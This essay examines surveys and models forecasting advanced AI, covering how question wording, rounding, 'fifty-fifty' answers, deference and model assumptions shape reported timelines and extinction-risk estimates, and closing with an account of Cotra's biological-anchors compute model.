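In the 2023 survey, the combined curves reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. The gap narrowed to 56 years in the December 2024 round, but this doesn't show that the answers became more consistent, because both dates had also come closer. FAOL was almost three times as far away as HLMI in 2016, and about four times as far in both 2023 and 2024.

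Respondents gave FAOL a far lower probability than HLMI. For 20 years ahead, the medians were 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI. A consistent forecaster should give FAOL about the same probability as HLMI for any year, or a higher one. If an occupation is itself a complex task, as the wording of the FAOL definition suggests, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL cannot come after HLMI. If an occupation is instead a bundle of tasks, those machines can do all of its parts, and only the work of fitting the parts together could remain.

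Sarma and colleagues make the 69-year gap look less strange than it is by citing it next to the older, easier definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. We would expect a wait between AI that can do the work of most professions and AI that can do the work of all of them, but the respondents never saw the older definition.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out that the two versions differed in more than the definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption," so FAOL respondents could allow for wars, bans or economic collapse.

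A rough calculation suggests that this instruction explains little. Suppose both groups held the same views about the technology, and every FAOL respondent lowered their probabilities to allow for a chance q that disruption prevents automation. The median for 20 years ahead would fall from 30% to 2% only if

30% × (1 − q) = 2%,

which makes q about 93%. It is hard to believe that the typical AI researcher thinks a disaster on that scale is nearly certain.

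The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before they reached the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could replace, and estimated when that would happen. FAOL is reached when the last occupation becomes automatable, so respondents who had just estimated a date for the hardest job they could think of had almost answered the question already. HLMI is likewise reached only with the last task, but nobody asked HLMI respondents to identify that task. They may have pictured a very capable machine and estimated when it would arrive.

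If this is what happened, the FAOL answers are the more careful ones. But the exercise could also have made them too late, because people who are asked to think of an obstacle will usually find one. An earlier version of the paper by Grace and colleagues sorts the occupations that respondents named. Computing and mathematics was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many respondents therefore expected jobs close to their own to be among the last automated. They may know the hidden difficulties of such jobs, or they may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate.

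The same version describes two misreadings that seemed possible after AI Impacts tested the questions on people. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks." They may also take FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, although the question includes an instruction to consider only feasibility.

Since the definition, the instruction and the preceding questions all changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. A cleaner experiment would be to ask people about the same series of occupations and then about HLMI. If their HLMI dates moved most of the way towards the FAOL dates, the preceding questions would explain most of the gap. AI Impacts has a good reason to keep its old questions unchanged, because it wants to compare survey rounds, but it could run this test on a small extra group.

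### Asking for years or for probabilities

The table also shows a large effect within each milestone. Among HLMI respondents who gave years, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years, so about half of them thought HLMI had at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If the respondents who gave probabilities held the same views, their median for that period should have been about 50%, but it was 30%. Their median reached 50% only for the 40-year period.

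This comparison uses only the raw answers, so the difference cannot come from the fitted curves or the method of averaging. The fitted curves also show it. Grace and colleagues report that the curve for fixed-probabilities respondents reaches 50% after 17 years (2040) and the curve for fixed-years respondents after 34 years (2057). The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups.

The effect also appears for narrower milestones. In Adamczewski's analysis of forecasts for retail sales jobs, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do them by 2043. About 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents gave 2043 or earlier as the date for a 50% chance. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

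The cause is unclear. One possible cause is that asking for the year in which the probability of HLMI reaches 90% presupposes that it will. A respondent who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that HLMI never arrives has no accurate year to give, and may write down one that is too early. The same person could easily answer a fixed-years question, for example with 0%, 5% and 20%. But this problem would mainly distort the 90% answers, and the two groups disagree even about the 50% date. The choice of periods may also matter, because someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may treat 10 years as "soon" and so give it a low probability. Offering some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead would test this.

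Evidence from outside AI Impacts' surveys is mixed. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. Like AI Impacts, they fixed the date for some respondents and the probability for others. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two wordings (p = 0.882).

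Their raw medians, however, varied with the question format. Researchers given fixed dates put the chance at 70% by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities reached 90% by the same year. Among the public, the fixed-date group gave 60% by 2100, and the fixed-probability group reached 90% by 2075. As in AI Impacts' data, fixed probabilities produced earlier forecasts. Asking for a year also presupposes that the milestone will happen. Dreksler and colleagues note that people asked for years could not answer "never," which may have made their dates too early and less reliable.

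Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate dates, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, so they weight the two equally. That choice is defensible, but the 17-year gap between the two wordings' dates, 2040 and 2057, is larger than the much-reported 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The shift is still meaningful because both rounds used the same mixture of wordings. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

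### Percentages or "1 in X"

The most dramatic wording effect concerns the risk of human extinction, not the date of a milestone. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters estimate such risks. Alongside the tournament, the institute put some of the same questions to members of the public, who were college graduates largely from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams and the institute.

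When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. It also tried another format, with examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and a request for an answer in the form "1 in X." The median was then 1 in 15 million. Both medians appear in Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique of a later survey. The ratio between them is

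0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000,

or nearly six orders of magnitude.

Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought that a list of very rare events had lowered the answers. Another blamed the format, because people associate "1 in a million" with lotteries and percentages with elections, where the numbers usually lie between 5% and 95%. The institute had changed the examples and the format together, so either could be right. The first reader proposed testing the two separately by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group ordinary events, such as a coin landing tails, expressed as "1 in 2."

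They also disagreed about whether experts would be as easily swayed. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect, since most of the experts already had views on extinction and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. A commenter replied that even if the change of format moved experts' estimates by a factor of only ten thousand, the usual figures for AI risk would be unrecognisable.

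This objection matters for AI Impacts' surveys, which ask for percentages and whose median respondent has repeatedly given a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that a respondent who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to type a whole number, would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. She points out that many respondents also gave 10% or much more. If a 5% answer really stands for something tiny, then either the people who gave higher answers are confused in the same way or the distribution has an odd gap where the sincere 5% answers should be. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, and that to her knowledge researchers have observed the effect only once.

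This is persuasive against the idea that people round tiny numbers up to 5%, but weaker against the possibility that they had no number in mind and the percentage format suggested a range to choose from. Grace's last point addresses that possibility better. Even if the effect proved common, someone would still have to show that the "1 in X" answers were more reliable. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

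Confusion about very small probabilities has less effect on the median date for a milestone, because that date depends on answers near 50%. It can matter more at the early end of a cumulative curve, where the probabilities are small. The median respondent gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years, but some who typed 0% may have meant one in 200 and others one in a billion, and both answers would be recorded identically.

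Rewording a question sometimes has only a small effect. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports responses to three versions of AI Impacts' extinction question, each put to a random group. Respondents asked about the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Adding "within the next 100 years", which can only reduce the probability, left the median unchanged and lowered the mean to 14.4%.

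The remaining version asked about the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome. This is only one way AI could cause it, so it cannot be more likely than AI causing it in any way. But the answers were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Naming a specific cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. The inconsistency is much smaller than a factor of 750,000, but the respondents here were AI researchers.

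### A predicted vote reported as a probability

LEAP had a different problem in 2025, which did not involve a randomised comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress, including in its announcement, but the figure was a predicted share of the panel.

Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that point as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer.

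A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say, in 2050, that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since today. Volcanologists will almost all agree on whether it has erupted, so the true percentage will be close to 0% or 100%, however likely an eruption is.

What a respondent should answer depends on how the institute scores the prediction. It uses squared error, which is the square of the difference between the predicted share a and the actual share S. The expected penalty is

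E[(S − a)²] = Var(S) + (E[S] − a)²,

and since a respondent can change only a, the best answer is the average share they expect, E[S]. Let p be their credence in rapid progress, h the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and l the share they expect to choose it anyway if it does not. The best answer is then

E[S] = p·h + (1 − p)·l.

If the panel is certain to recognise the truth, h is 100% and l is 0%, so the answer equals p. The institute's first reading is correct in this special case, and a volcano forecaster who knew the scoring rule would answer with their probability. But a respondent who expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise, would answer 23% with a credence of only 7.5%. Another respondent, who expects 60% and 0%, would give the same answer with a credence of about 38%. If the rule penalised the plain difference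 instead of its square, the best answer would be the median of the expected shares, and someone certain that the whole panel would recognise the truth should answer 0% whenever p is below one half.

Probably not many panelists worked through any of this. If the institute's own staff mistook the answers for probabilities, some respondents probably did too, and nobody can now tell which ones.

Bouchard's original complaint was about the three scenarios. Even the slow one describes considerable progress, with AI able to handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots able to unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents had no option for stagnation. Bouchard argues that starting the list so high may anchor people, leading them to treat rapid change as normal.

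A co-author of the report, replying in a personal capacity, said that "best matching" addresses this because a panelist who expects stagnation can choose the slow scenario as the nearest. The co-author also said that more scenarios would have made a long question longer, that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. Another commenter found this last point astonishing and concluded that if panelists disagree about what AI can do today, the question mixes that disagreement with their forecasts.

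The defence shows that a careful respondent could answer sensibly, but the list may still have affected the answers. Bouchard is right that a single version of a question cannot reveal how much its options influence people. To measure this, the institute would have to give a randomly chosen part of the panel a list that starts with stagnation. The author said that LEAP was already including such tests.

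The author at first also defended reporting the answers as probabilities. Nobody can objectively measure which scenario has come about, so the institute planned to use the panel's later verdict in place of the truth, which would let it score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. That is a sensible reason to ask about the vote, but it would have been better to ask for each respondent's own probability as well, particularly since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's report, aims to map what experts believe. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement.

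### Answers formed during the survey

AI researchers' forecasts differ by a factor of two depending on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. If most researchers already had a settled cumulative probability curve in mind, the two wordings would produce consistent answers, just as people who know their age answer consistently whether a form asks for their age or their year of birth. Most respondents must therefore be working out at least part of their answer when they see the question, using whatever information it contains. This isn't surprising, since few of them had prepared for the survey. Adamczewski remarks that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable." The effect of wording also means that some of the apparent disagreement among experts doesn't reflect differences between people.

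Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings can measure how much the wording changes their forecasts, but not how accurate those forecasts are. The FAOL date might be more accurate because respondents had just thought about hard cases, or less accurate because they had thought almost only about those cases. Averaging the forecasts would not solve this unless their errors happened to fall in opposite directions. Even if both wordings produced the same date, respondents could all be making the same mistake.

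Data from the 2023 round can be used to test which form of timing question produces more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model. For each task, some respondents estimated the probability that AI could do it by fixed years, while others estimated the years by which it would reach fixed probabilities. As AI systems master these tasks, anyone with the published data can score the two groups separately.

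## What belief a single number expresses

Suppose an AI researcher writes on a questionnaire at the end of 2026 that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. If the researcher has thought hard about the question and would defend 50% against someone who said 40%, the answer may be a point on their cumulative probability curve, as readers will probably assume. But people also write "50% by 2045" when they have rounded some other number, have no idea, or are repeating what a colleague told them.

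### What the respondent had in mind

Two respondents can give the same number while thinking of different events. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace lists this as a weakness of her own survey. The survey asks about extinction and similarly severe disempowerment together, so nobody knows how much of each answer is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers commonly worry more about issues other than extinction. Reporting the median answer as "a 5% risk of extinction" may therefore misstate what the typical respondent believes.

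Respondents can also assume different background conditions. The HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Suppose two researchers both think there is a one-in-five chance that a war or a ban will prevent HLMI before 2045, and both answer 50%. One followed the instruction, so her overall probability is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The other overlooked it, so his 50% already accounts for the risk of disruption. He must therefore think HLMI has a 62.5% chance if nothing disrupts research, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%, which makes him considerably more optimistic about the technology than she is.

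Sometimes the number is a rough translation of a non-numerical belief. AI researchers know a lot about what current systems lack. One may believe that major pieces are missing and that nobody knows how to find them, while another believes that only engineering remains. Neither belief includes a date, so the researcher who thinks pieces are missing has to guess how long unknown discoveries will take, and expertise in machine learning doesn't help much with that. Two researchers who agree completely about the missing pieces could answer 2045 and 2090, and the survey would record a 45-year disagreement. Question wording affects the answers, which suggests that many respondents translate their beliefs into numbers on the spot.

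### Rounded answers

The US Health and Retirement Study regularly asks older Americans for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or losing a job. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examines rounding in the answers to every such question from 2002 to 2014, an average of about 107 answers per person. One question asked for the chance of an economic depression in the United States within ten years. Of roughly 50,000 responses, 23% were 50 and 40% were other multiples of ten between 10 and 90. Only about 1% were not multiples of five.

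In 2014, only about 5% of respondents answered every question with 0, 50 or 100. For three quarters, the finest answer was a multiple of ten or five, and 18% gave at least one finer answer. About half were more precise near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so they might distinguish 2% from 5% but not 45% from 50%. Only about one in twenty were more precise in the middle. Stated probabilities therefore tend to be least exact in the middle of the scale, which is where forecasters of AI milestones look for their headline date.

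Giustinelli and colleagues replace each answer with an interval based on how the person tends to round. If someone answers questions about money with 5, 85, 30 and 60, they infer that this person rounds to the nearest 5 or finer in the tails and to the nearest 10 or finer in the centre. They require evidence from at least two answers before assuming that a person is being precise, because wrongly assuming precision could leave the true belief outside the interval.

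The flatter a person's cumulative curve, the wider the range of dates that fit a rounded probability. For example, the *Astral Codex Ten* curve for knowledge work rises from 25% in 2027 to 50% in 2034 and 75% in 2045. Someone with that curve who rounds to the nearest ten would say "50%" only about years fairly close to 2034, but someone who uses only 0, 50 and 100 could say it about any year from 2027 to 2045.

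People may round because a round number is easier to say, or because they don't have an exact number to report. To find out which, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (*Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, 2019) used a 2016 survey of participants in the same study who did not have dementia. They asked for the percent chance that the person would develop it, and then whether the answer was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could give a more exact number or, if they were uncertain, a range.

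Nearly half of the respondents had a range in mind. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. A sizeable share of these respondents had first given a number outside their range. Among those who had a single number in mind, almost a third had rounded it in their first answer. They also tended to overstate very small probabilities at first and understate large ones.

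The respondents were not AI researchers, but one result suggests that expertise may not remove the problem. More educated respondents rounded less often but were more likely to have a range of probabilities in mind. The economists had chosen dementia partly because no tool predicts a healthy person's individual risk, so they expected many people to be unsure of the probability itself. Forecasters of HLMI also lack a tool that predicts its date.

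### "Fifty-fifty" as an expression of ignorance

An answer of 50% is ambiguous because "fifty-fifty" is also an everyday phrase for not knowing. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, started from surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, where answers spiked at 50, far above any sensible estimate. In two studies, they found that the spike appeared when people had to come up with a number and vanished when people chose from a scale with explicit options. They concluded that some respondents wrote 50 to mean that they had no idea.

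In *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 respondents estimated their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then said whether their answer was a good estimate or meant they did not know. Respondents explained answers of 50% as "don't know" more often than other answers, and this was more common among people with less education and weaker number skills. Estimates explained as "don't know" were also less closely related to age and illness, so they contained less information about the person's actual risk.

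In the dementia study, by contrast, Giustinelli and colleagues found that people who first answered 0, 50 or 100 were no more likely than others to be imprecise. The two findings could both be true, because when nearly half of all respondents are unsure of the probability, a 50 doesn't necessarily signal more ignorance than other answers. It seems safest to conclude that some 50s mean "no idea" and that nobody can tell which ones from the number alone.

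Even a modest share of such answers can distort an average. If 90% of respondents give an unlikely event a 5% chance on average, and the other 10% write 50 because they have no idea, the overall average is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%,

almost double the considered estimate. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, treat this as a practical problem for analysts and look at ways to redistribute the excess 50s. For AI milestones, the distortion would be largest for years in which the considered answers are near 0% or 100%. Around the median date it would hardly matter, since the stray 50s would agree with the average.

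ESPAI's design partly avoids this problem. Its fixed-probabilities questions already contain the 50%, so respondents can't write 50 to express ignorance. But a researcher with no idea when HLMI will arrive still has to give an answer, and may write "20 years" to express the same ignorance. Respondents to the fixed-years questions choose their own percentages. They are probably less prone to the "fifty-fifty" habit than the general public because they are highly educated and used to numbers, though that is an inference from surveys about health.

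### How much evidence is behind the number

A considered 50% can rest on a great deal of evidence or on almost none. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence, meaning roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds to the weight either way.

Coins make this concrete. Ana has seen a coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Ben has a bent coin that he has never seen tossed, and he considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If they start from the same assumption about bias, then after h heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is

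(h + 1) / (n + 2).

Each coin then lands heads once. Ana's probability rises from 50% to 502/1,003, or 50.05%, while Ben's rises to 2/3. Philosophers, following Brian Skyrms, would call Ana's credence more resilient, meaning that plausible new evidence moves it less.

A forecast's resilience indicates how seriously to take a change of mind. If an expert moves from 50% by 2045 to 80% after a single product launch, the original 50% rested on little evidence. Like Ben, the expert isn't irrational for this, but someone planning a ten-year programme around the 50% would have wanted to know how easily it could change.

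Some philosophers go further and say that Ben shouldn't have a single number. They think someone with little evidence should have an imprecise credence, which they represent as a set of probabilities, such as everything from 30% to 70%. Isaac Levi and Henry Kyburg developed early theories of this kind. The dementia study shows that many people report such ranges, but a study of how people think can't show that they are right to hold them.

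The main objection is that choices force a rational person to act as if they had one number. Adam Elga has made the point with a pair of bets, which can be adapted to HLMI. One bet loses $10 if HLMI arrives by 2045 and wins $15 if it doesn't. The other wins $15 if HLMI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. For a probability p, the expected gains are

15 − 25p dollars and 25p − 10 dollars.

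The bet against HLMI is worth taking if p is below 60%, and the bet on it if p is above 40%, so anyone with a single p will take at least one. But if someone's credence spans 30% to 70%, each bet has a negative expected gain for some values in that range. Most theories of imprecise credence would allow this person to refuse both bets, one after the other, and so give up a guaranteed $5.

Defenders of imprecise credences reply that this person can foresee both bets and decide to accept both. Elga's side answers that the decision about the second bet would then depend on whether the person accepted the first, even though the first no longer affects what the second is worth. I think many forecasters would prefer to reply that people can pick a number to act on without believing that their evidence singles it out. A doctor may have to choose one dose when the evidence supports a range.

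A survey respondent who has to enter a single number is in a similar position. Even if Elga is right that every rational person has one exact credence, that credence doesn't show the weight of evidence behind it. Ana and Ben both have exact credences, but a survey that recorded only "50%" for each would leave out the difference in their evidence.

### Beliefs that come from other people

Forecasters distinguish between an independent impression, which a person forms from their own reasoning, and an all-things-considered view, which also accounts for what others believe and the chance that the person's own reasoning is wrong. When a question asks only for a probability, respondents must decide which one to give.

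Suppose three forecasters have independent impressions of 80%, 50% and 20% for HLMI by 2045. They talk, decide that none of them is obviously wiser than the others, and all adopt the average, 50%. This may have improved their forecasts. But someone who hears only the final answers will see complete agreement, even though the forecasters' independent impressions ranged from 20% to 80%. If this listener treats the answers as independent, 50% will seem much better supported than it is.

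The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argues that people often defer to others on AI timelines. It suggests that probably only a small fraction of the people who state dates for AI have worked out their own view, and that most of what everyone "knows" may come from the same ten or so people, though ten is a guess. People could then be too slow to revise their credences, because they think they have more evidence than they do. Groups of friends could also converge on similar dates without good reason.

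Copying makes an average forecast less reliable. If 100 forecasters make independent errors of typical size σ, the typical error of their average is σ/√100, or 0.1σ. If the 100 have instead copied ten independent forecasters, with ten people copying each, the typical error is σ/√10, or about 0.32σ, which is about three times as large for the same sample size.

Deferring to others is still reasonable, since few people have time to study the question. A minister with one adviser should want that adviser's all-things-considered view. But someone combining many answers should prefer independent impressions, because they can do the combining themselves and will otherwise count the most influential people's views several times.

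### Two experts who both say 50% by 2045

Even if a number is exact, independent and well supported, it is only one point on a curve. Two experts at the end of 2026 could both truthfully say that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2045, yet hold different beliefs about when it will arrive. Chen extrapolates a steady trend and is sure that HLMI will arrive in one of the ten years from 2041 to 2050, each equally likely. Dara gives a 50% chance that current methods will produce HLMI by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance that they will fail and HLMI will not arrive until after 2100.

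If a survey asks Dara for the year in which the probability reaches 50%, she could answer 2031 or 2099 as well as 2045, because her curve is flat in between. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from her answer of 2045, which she regards as one of the least likely years.

Their plans should differ a great deal. An emergency plan might cost a government 1 unit and prevent a loss of 10, but only if HLMI arrives before 2031. The plan's expected benefit is zero by Chen's credences. By Dara's it is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which would justify adopting the plan at once. A new inspectorate that takes ten years to build would open in 2037. For Chen, that leaves time to test it before 2041. If Dara is right, it will open either at least six years too late or more than sixty years too early. She should favour measures that work within four years, along with savings and basic research that will keep their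 value if HLMI arrives decades later.

Suppose that HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2035, and the experts have learned nothing else relevant. If F is the cumulative curve from 2026, the updated probability of HLMI by 2045 is

(F(2045) − F(2035)) / (1 − F(2035)).

Chen had F(2035) = 0, so his probability stays at (0.5 − 0)/1 = 50%. He gave the milestone no chance of arriving by 2035, so nine years without it are no evidence against his forecast. Dara had F(2035) = 0.5, so her probability falls to (0.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0%.

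Real experts would be less certain than Dara and Chen. If Dara had put 49% on the years up to 2035 and 1% on the following ten, and the milestone had not arrived by 2035, her probability of arrival by 2045 would fall to 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. If Chen had put 5% on the first period and 45% on the second, his would fall only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%.

A third forecaster, Eve, has no idea when HLMI will arrive and thinks it has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. She sets that yearly chance so that the probability of HLMI by 2045, 19 years away, is 50%. After nine years without HLMI, her probability of seeing it by 2045 is 1 − 0.5^(10/19), or about 31%.

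| | Chance by 2030, as of 2026 | Chance by 2045, as of 2026 | Chance by 2045, if nothing by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Dara | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Eve | 14% | 50% | 31% |

A reader could not tell from the middle column alone which of the three had changed their mind in 2035 and which had followed through on what they already believed.

### Why the guesses may still be worth having

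The numbers could mean many different things, and Katja Grace accepts in AI Impacts' FAQ that they are probably not reliable forecasts. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway.

People making policy can't avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology, or regulates it carefully, is acting on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes the guess down. Grace agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better where one exists. Where none does, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision.

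Her other reason is that the answers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. People have often said or assumed this, and if it were true, the public could reasonably feel reassured. Thousands of researchers have now answered, and the median probability of extinction or something similarly bad has never been below 5%.

This second argument is stronger because it works even if the numbers are imprecise. To refute "no expert is concerned," it doesn't matter whether a respondent's 10% is really 7% or 15%, or whether the respondent pictured extinction or permanent disempowerment. It would matter if most of the answers stood for tiny probabilities, but Grace has reasonable replies to that.

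The argument that guesses are unavoidable supports using the dates only to the extent that they contain information the decision-maker lacks. Ordinary rounding does little harm, since some people round up and others round down. But if a large share of respondents wrote "20 years" because they had no idea, a bigger sample would only give a more precise estimate of that default answer. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and responding with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact figures.

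### Whose belief is a model's output?

An explicit model doesn't round, and it doesn't say "fifty-fifty" when it has no data. But its output is a probability on the condition that its assumptions are true. If M stands for those assumptions, the model gives P(T ≤ t | M), and a person's actual credence is

P(T ≤ t) = P(T ≤ t | M) · P(M) + P(T ≤ t | not M) · P(not M).

Someone can build a model, consider it the best available, and still not believe its output, because they give "not M" a substantial probability.

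The gap can be very large, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute found when they put other people's estimates into Epoch AI's Direct Approach. This model computes a date for transformative AI from inputs that include spending on training and the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch's default inputs gave a median of 2036. Hadshar replaced only the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress, using forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks. The table compares the results with what the same groups said when the institute asked them directly.

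| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's median date, with the group's inputs | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070, with the group's inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Group's own stated probability by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' inputs produced a probability of 53%, about 14 times the 3.75% they stated. If we treat the group as one consistent person who accepts the 53% as conditional on the model's assumptions (M), they can give those assumptions a probability of at most 3.75/53, or about 7%, because P(T ≤ t) can't be smaller than P(T ≤ t | M) · P(M). For the experts, the limit is 16/65, or about 25%.

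These limits are rough because the figures are group medians and the direct question counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year was more than 15% above its previous peak. A forecaster could accept everything in the model about what AI will be able to do and still doubt that the economy would grow that fast.

The directly stated numbers aren't necessarily the considered ones. During the tournament, the median superforecaster gave growth of that size a 2.75% chance by 2100. In the survey afterwards, the median was 3.75% by 2070, although such growth can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The superforecasters may have changed their minds in between, or they may never have had a settled view about so unusual an event.

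Epoch AI says, in a passage quoted by Hadshar, that its outputs "should not be construed as the authors' all-things-considered views" and are meant to illustrate what well-informed extrapolation predicts. Lifland and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* instead gives an all-things-considered forecast. Both practices are fine, but a chart that places their dates side by side compares an extrapolation with what forecasters believe.

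### Questions that would reduce the ambiguity

Surveyors could resolve much of this ambiguity with the follow-up questions from the dementia study, which would transfer easily to AI milestones. After each answer, the surveyor would ask whether it was exact or rounded, and anyone who rounded could give a range. This would distinguish a considered 50% from a 50% that means "somewhere between 10 and 90."

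A survey can distinguish Chen's beliefs from Dara's by asking for several points on the curve, as ESPAI's fixed-years questions about HLMI already do. For 10, 20 and 40 years after 2026, Chen would answer 0%, 60% and 100%, while Dara would answer 50% each time. The raw answers preserve this difference, but the fitted curves lose some of it because a gamma curve cannot rise quickly to 50% and stay exactly there for seventy years.

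Respondents could also say where their view came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* includes sample answers. One person thought for half an hour, put their own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept the model's assumptions. Another defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. A third has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. Without these explanations, all three might have given only a year.

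Asking respondents for their reasons would show whether they are extrapolating a trend, waiting for a missing discovery or picturing a different event altogether. But reasons take longer to write and analyse, and a survey of about 15 minutes can't include many such questions without losing respondents. AI Impacts already keeps the burden small by putting open-ended questions to a random subset.

One more question would test whether a respondent has a considered curve. The surveyor could ask for the probability of HLMI by 2035 and by 2045, and later ask, "If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2035, and you have learned nothing else, what is the chance that it arrives by 2045?" The first two answers determine what the third should be. Someone who says 20% and 50% should then say 0.3/0.8, or about 38%. Many people would miss by a few points because the arithmetic is awkward, but an answer of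 80% would show that the respondent's 50% for 2045 did not come from a considered curve.

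## Models that start from computing power or from base rates

The best-known explicit forecast of transformative AI comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compares training an AI system with producing a human brain. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, keeps that model's projections of available computing power but not its comparison with the brain. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, from 2021, estimate the chance of success from how long researchers have tried without succeeding. Forecasters have since moved to newer models that reuse many parts of these three.

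### How much computation training might take

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wanted to know whether transformative AI was at least 10% likely by 2036. Cotra (2020), who worked there, addresses a narrower question in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* by estimating when a developer could afford the computation to train a single model that would be transformative if many copies of it were running.

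One could instead plot what AI has achieved so far and extend the line. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said that nobody agrees on what to plot. Some people estimate that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and conclude that the rest will take a thousand years. Others count vision, hearing and language as solved and conclude that only a couple of years remain. Computation can at least be counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

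Cotra starts with the brain because it shows that general intelligence is possible. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten operations, which gives a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Cotra then multiplies the estimate by ten, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and capture less detail.

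Hardware that could run a brain-sized network already existed. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explanation of Cotra's model on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a Japanese supercomputer that could do 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training such a network takes far more computation. The same machine would need about 300,000 years to do 10³⁰ operations, which is near the bottom of Cotra's estimates for training.

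Those estimates come from a formula:

C = F × H × K·P^α.

C is the number of operations needed for training, and F is the number of operations the model does per second of experience. The last term, K·P^α, is the number of examples a network with P adjustable parameters must learn from. K and α describe how the number of examples needed has grown with size in existing networks. Cotra uses about 3 × 10¹⁴ for P and about 0.8 for α. With that α, a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

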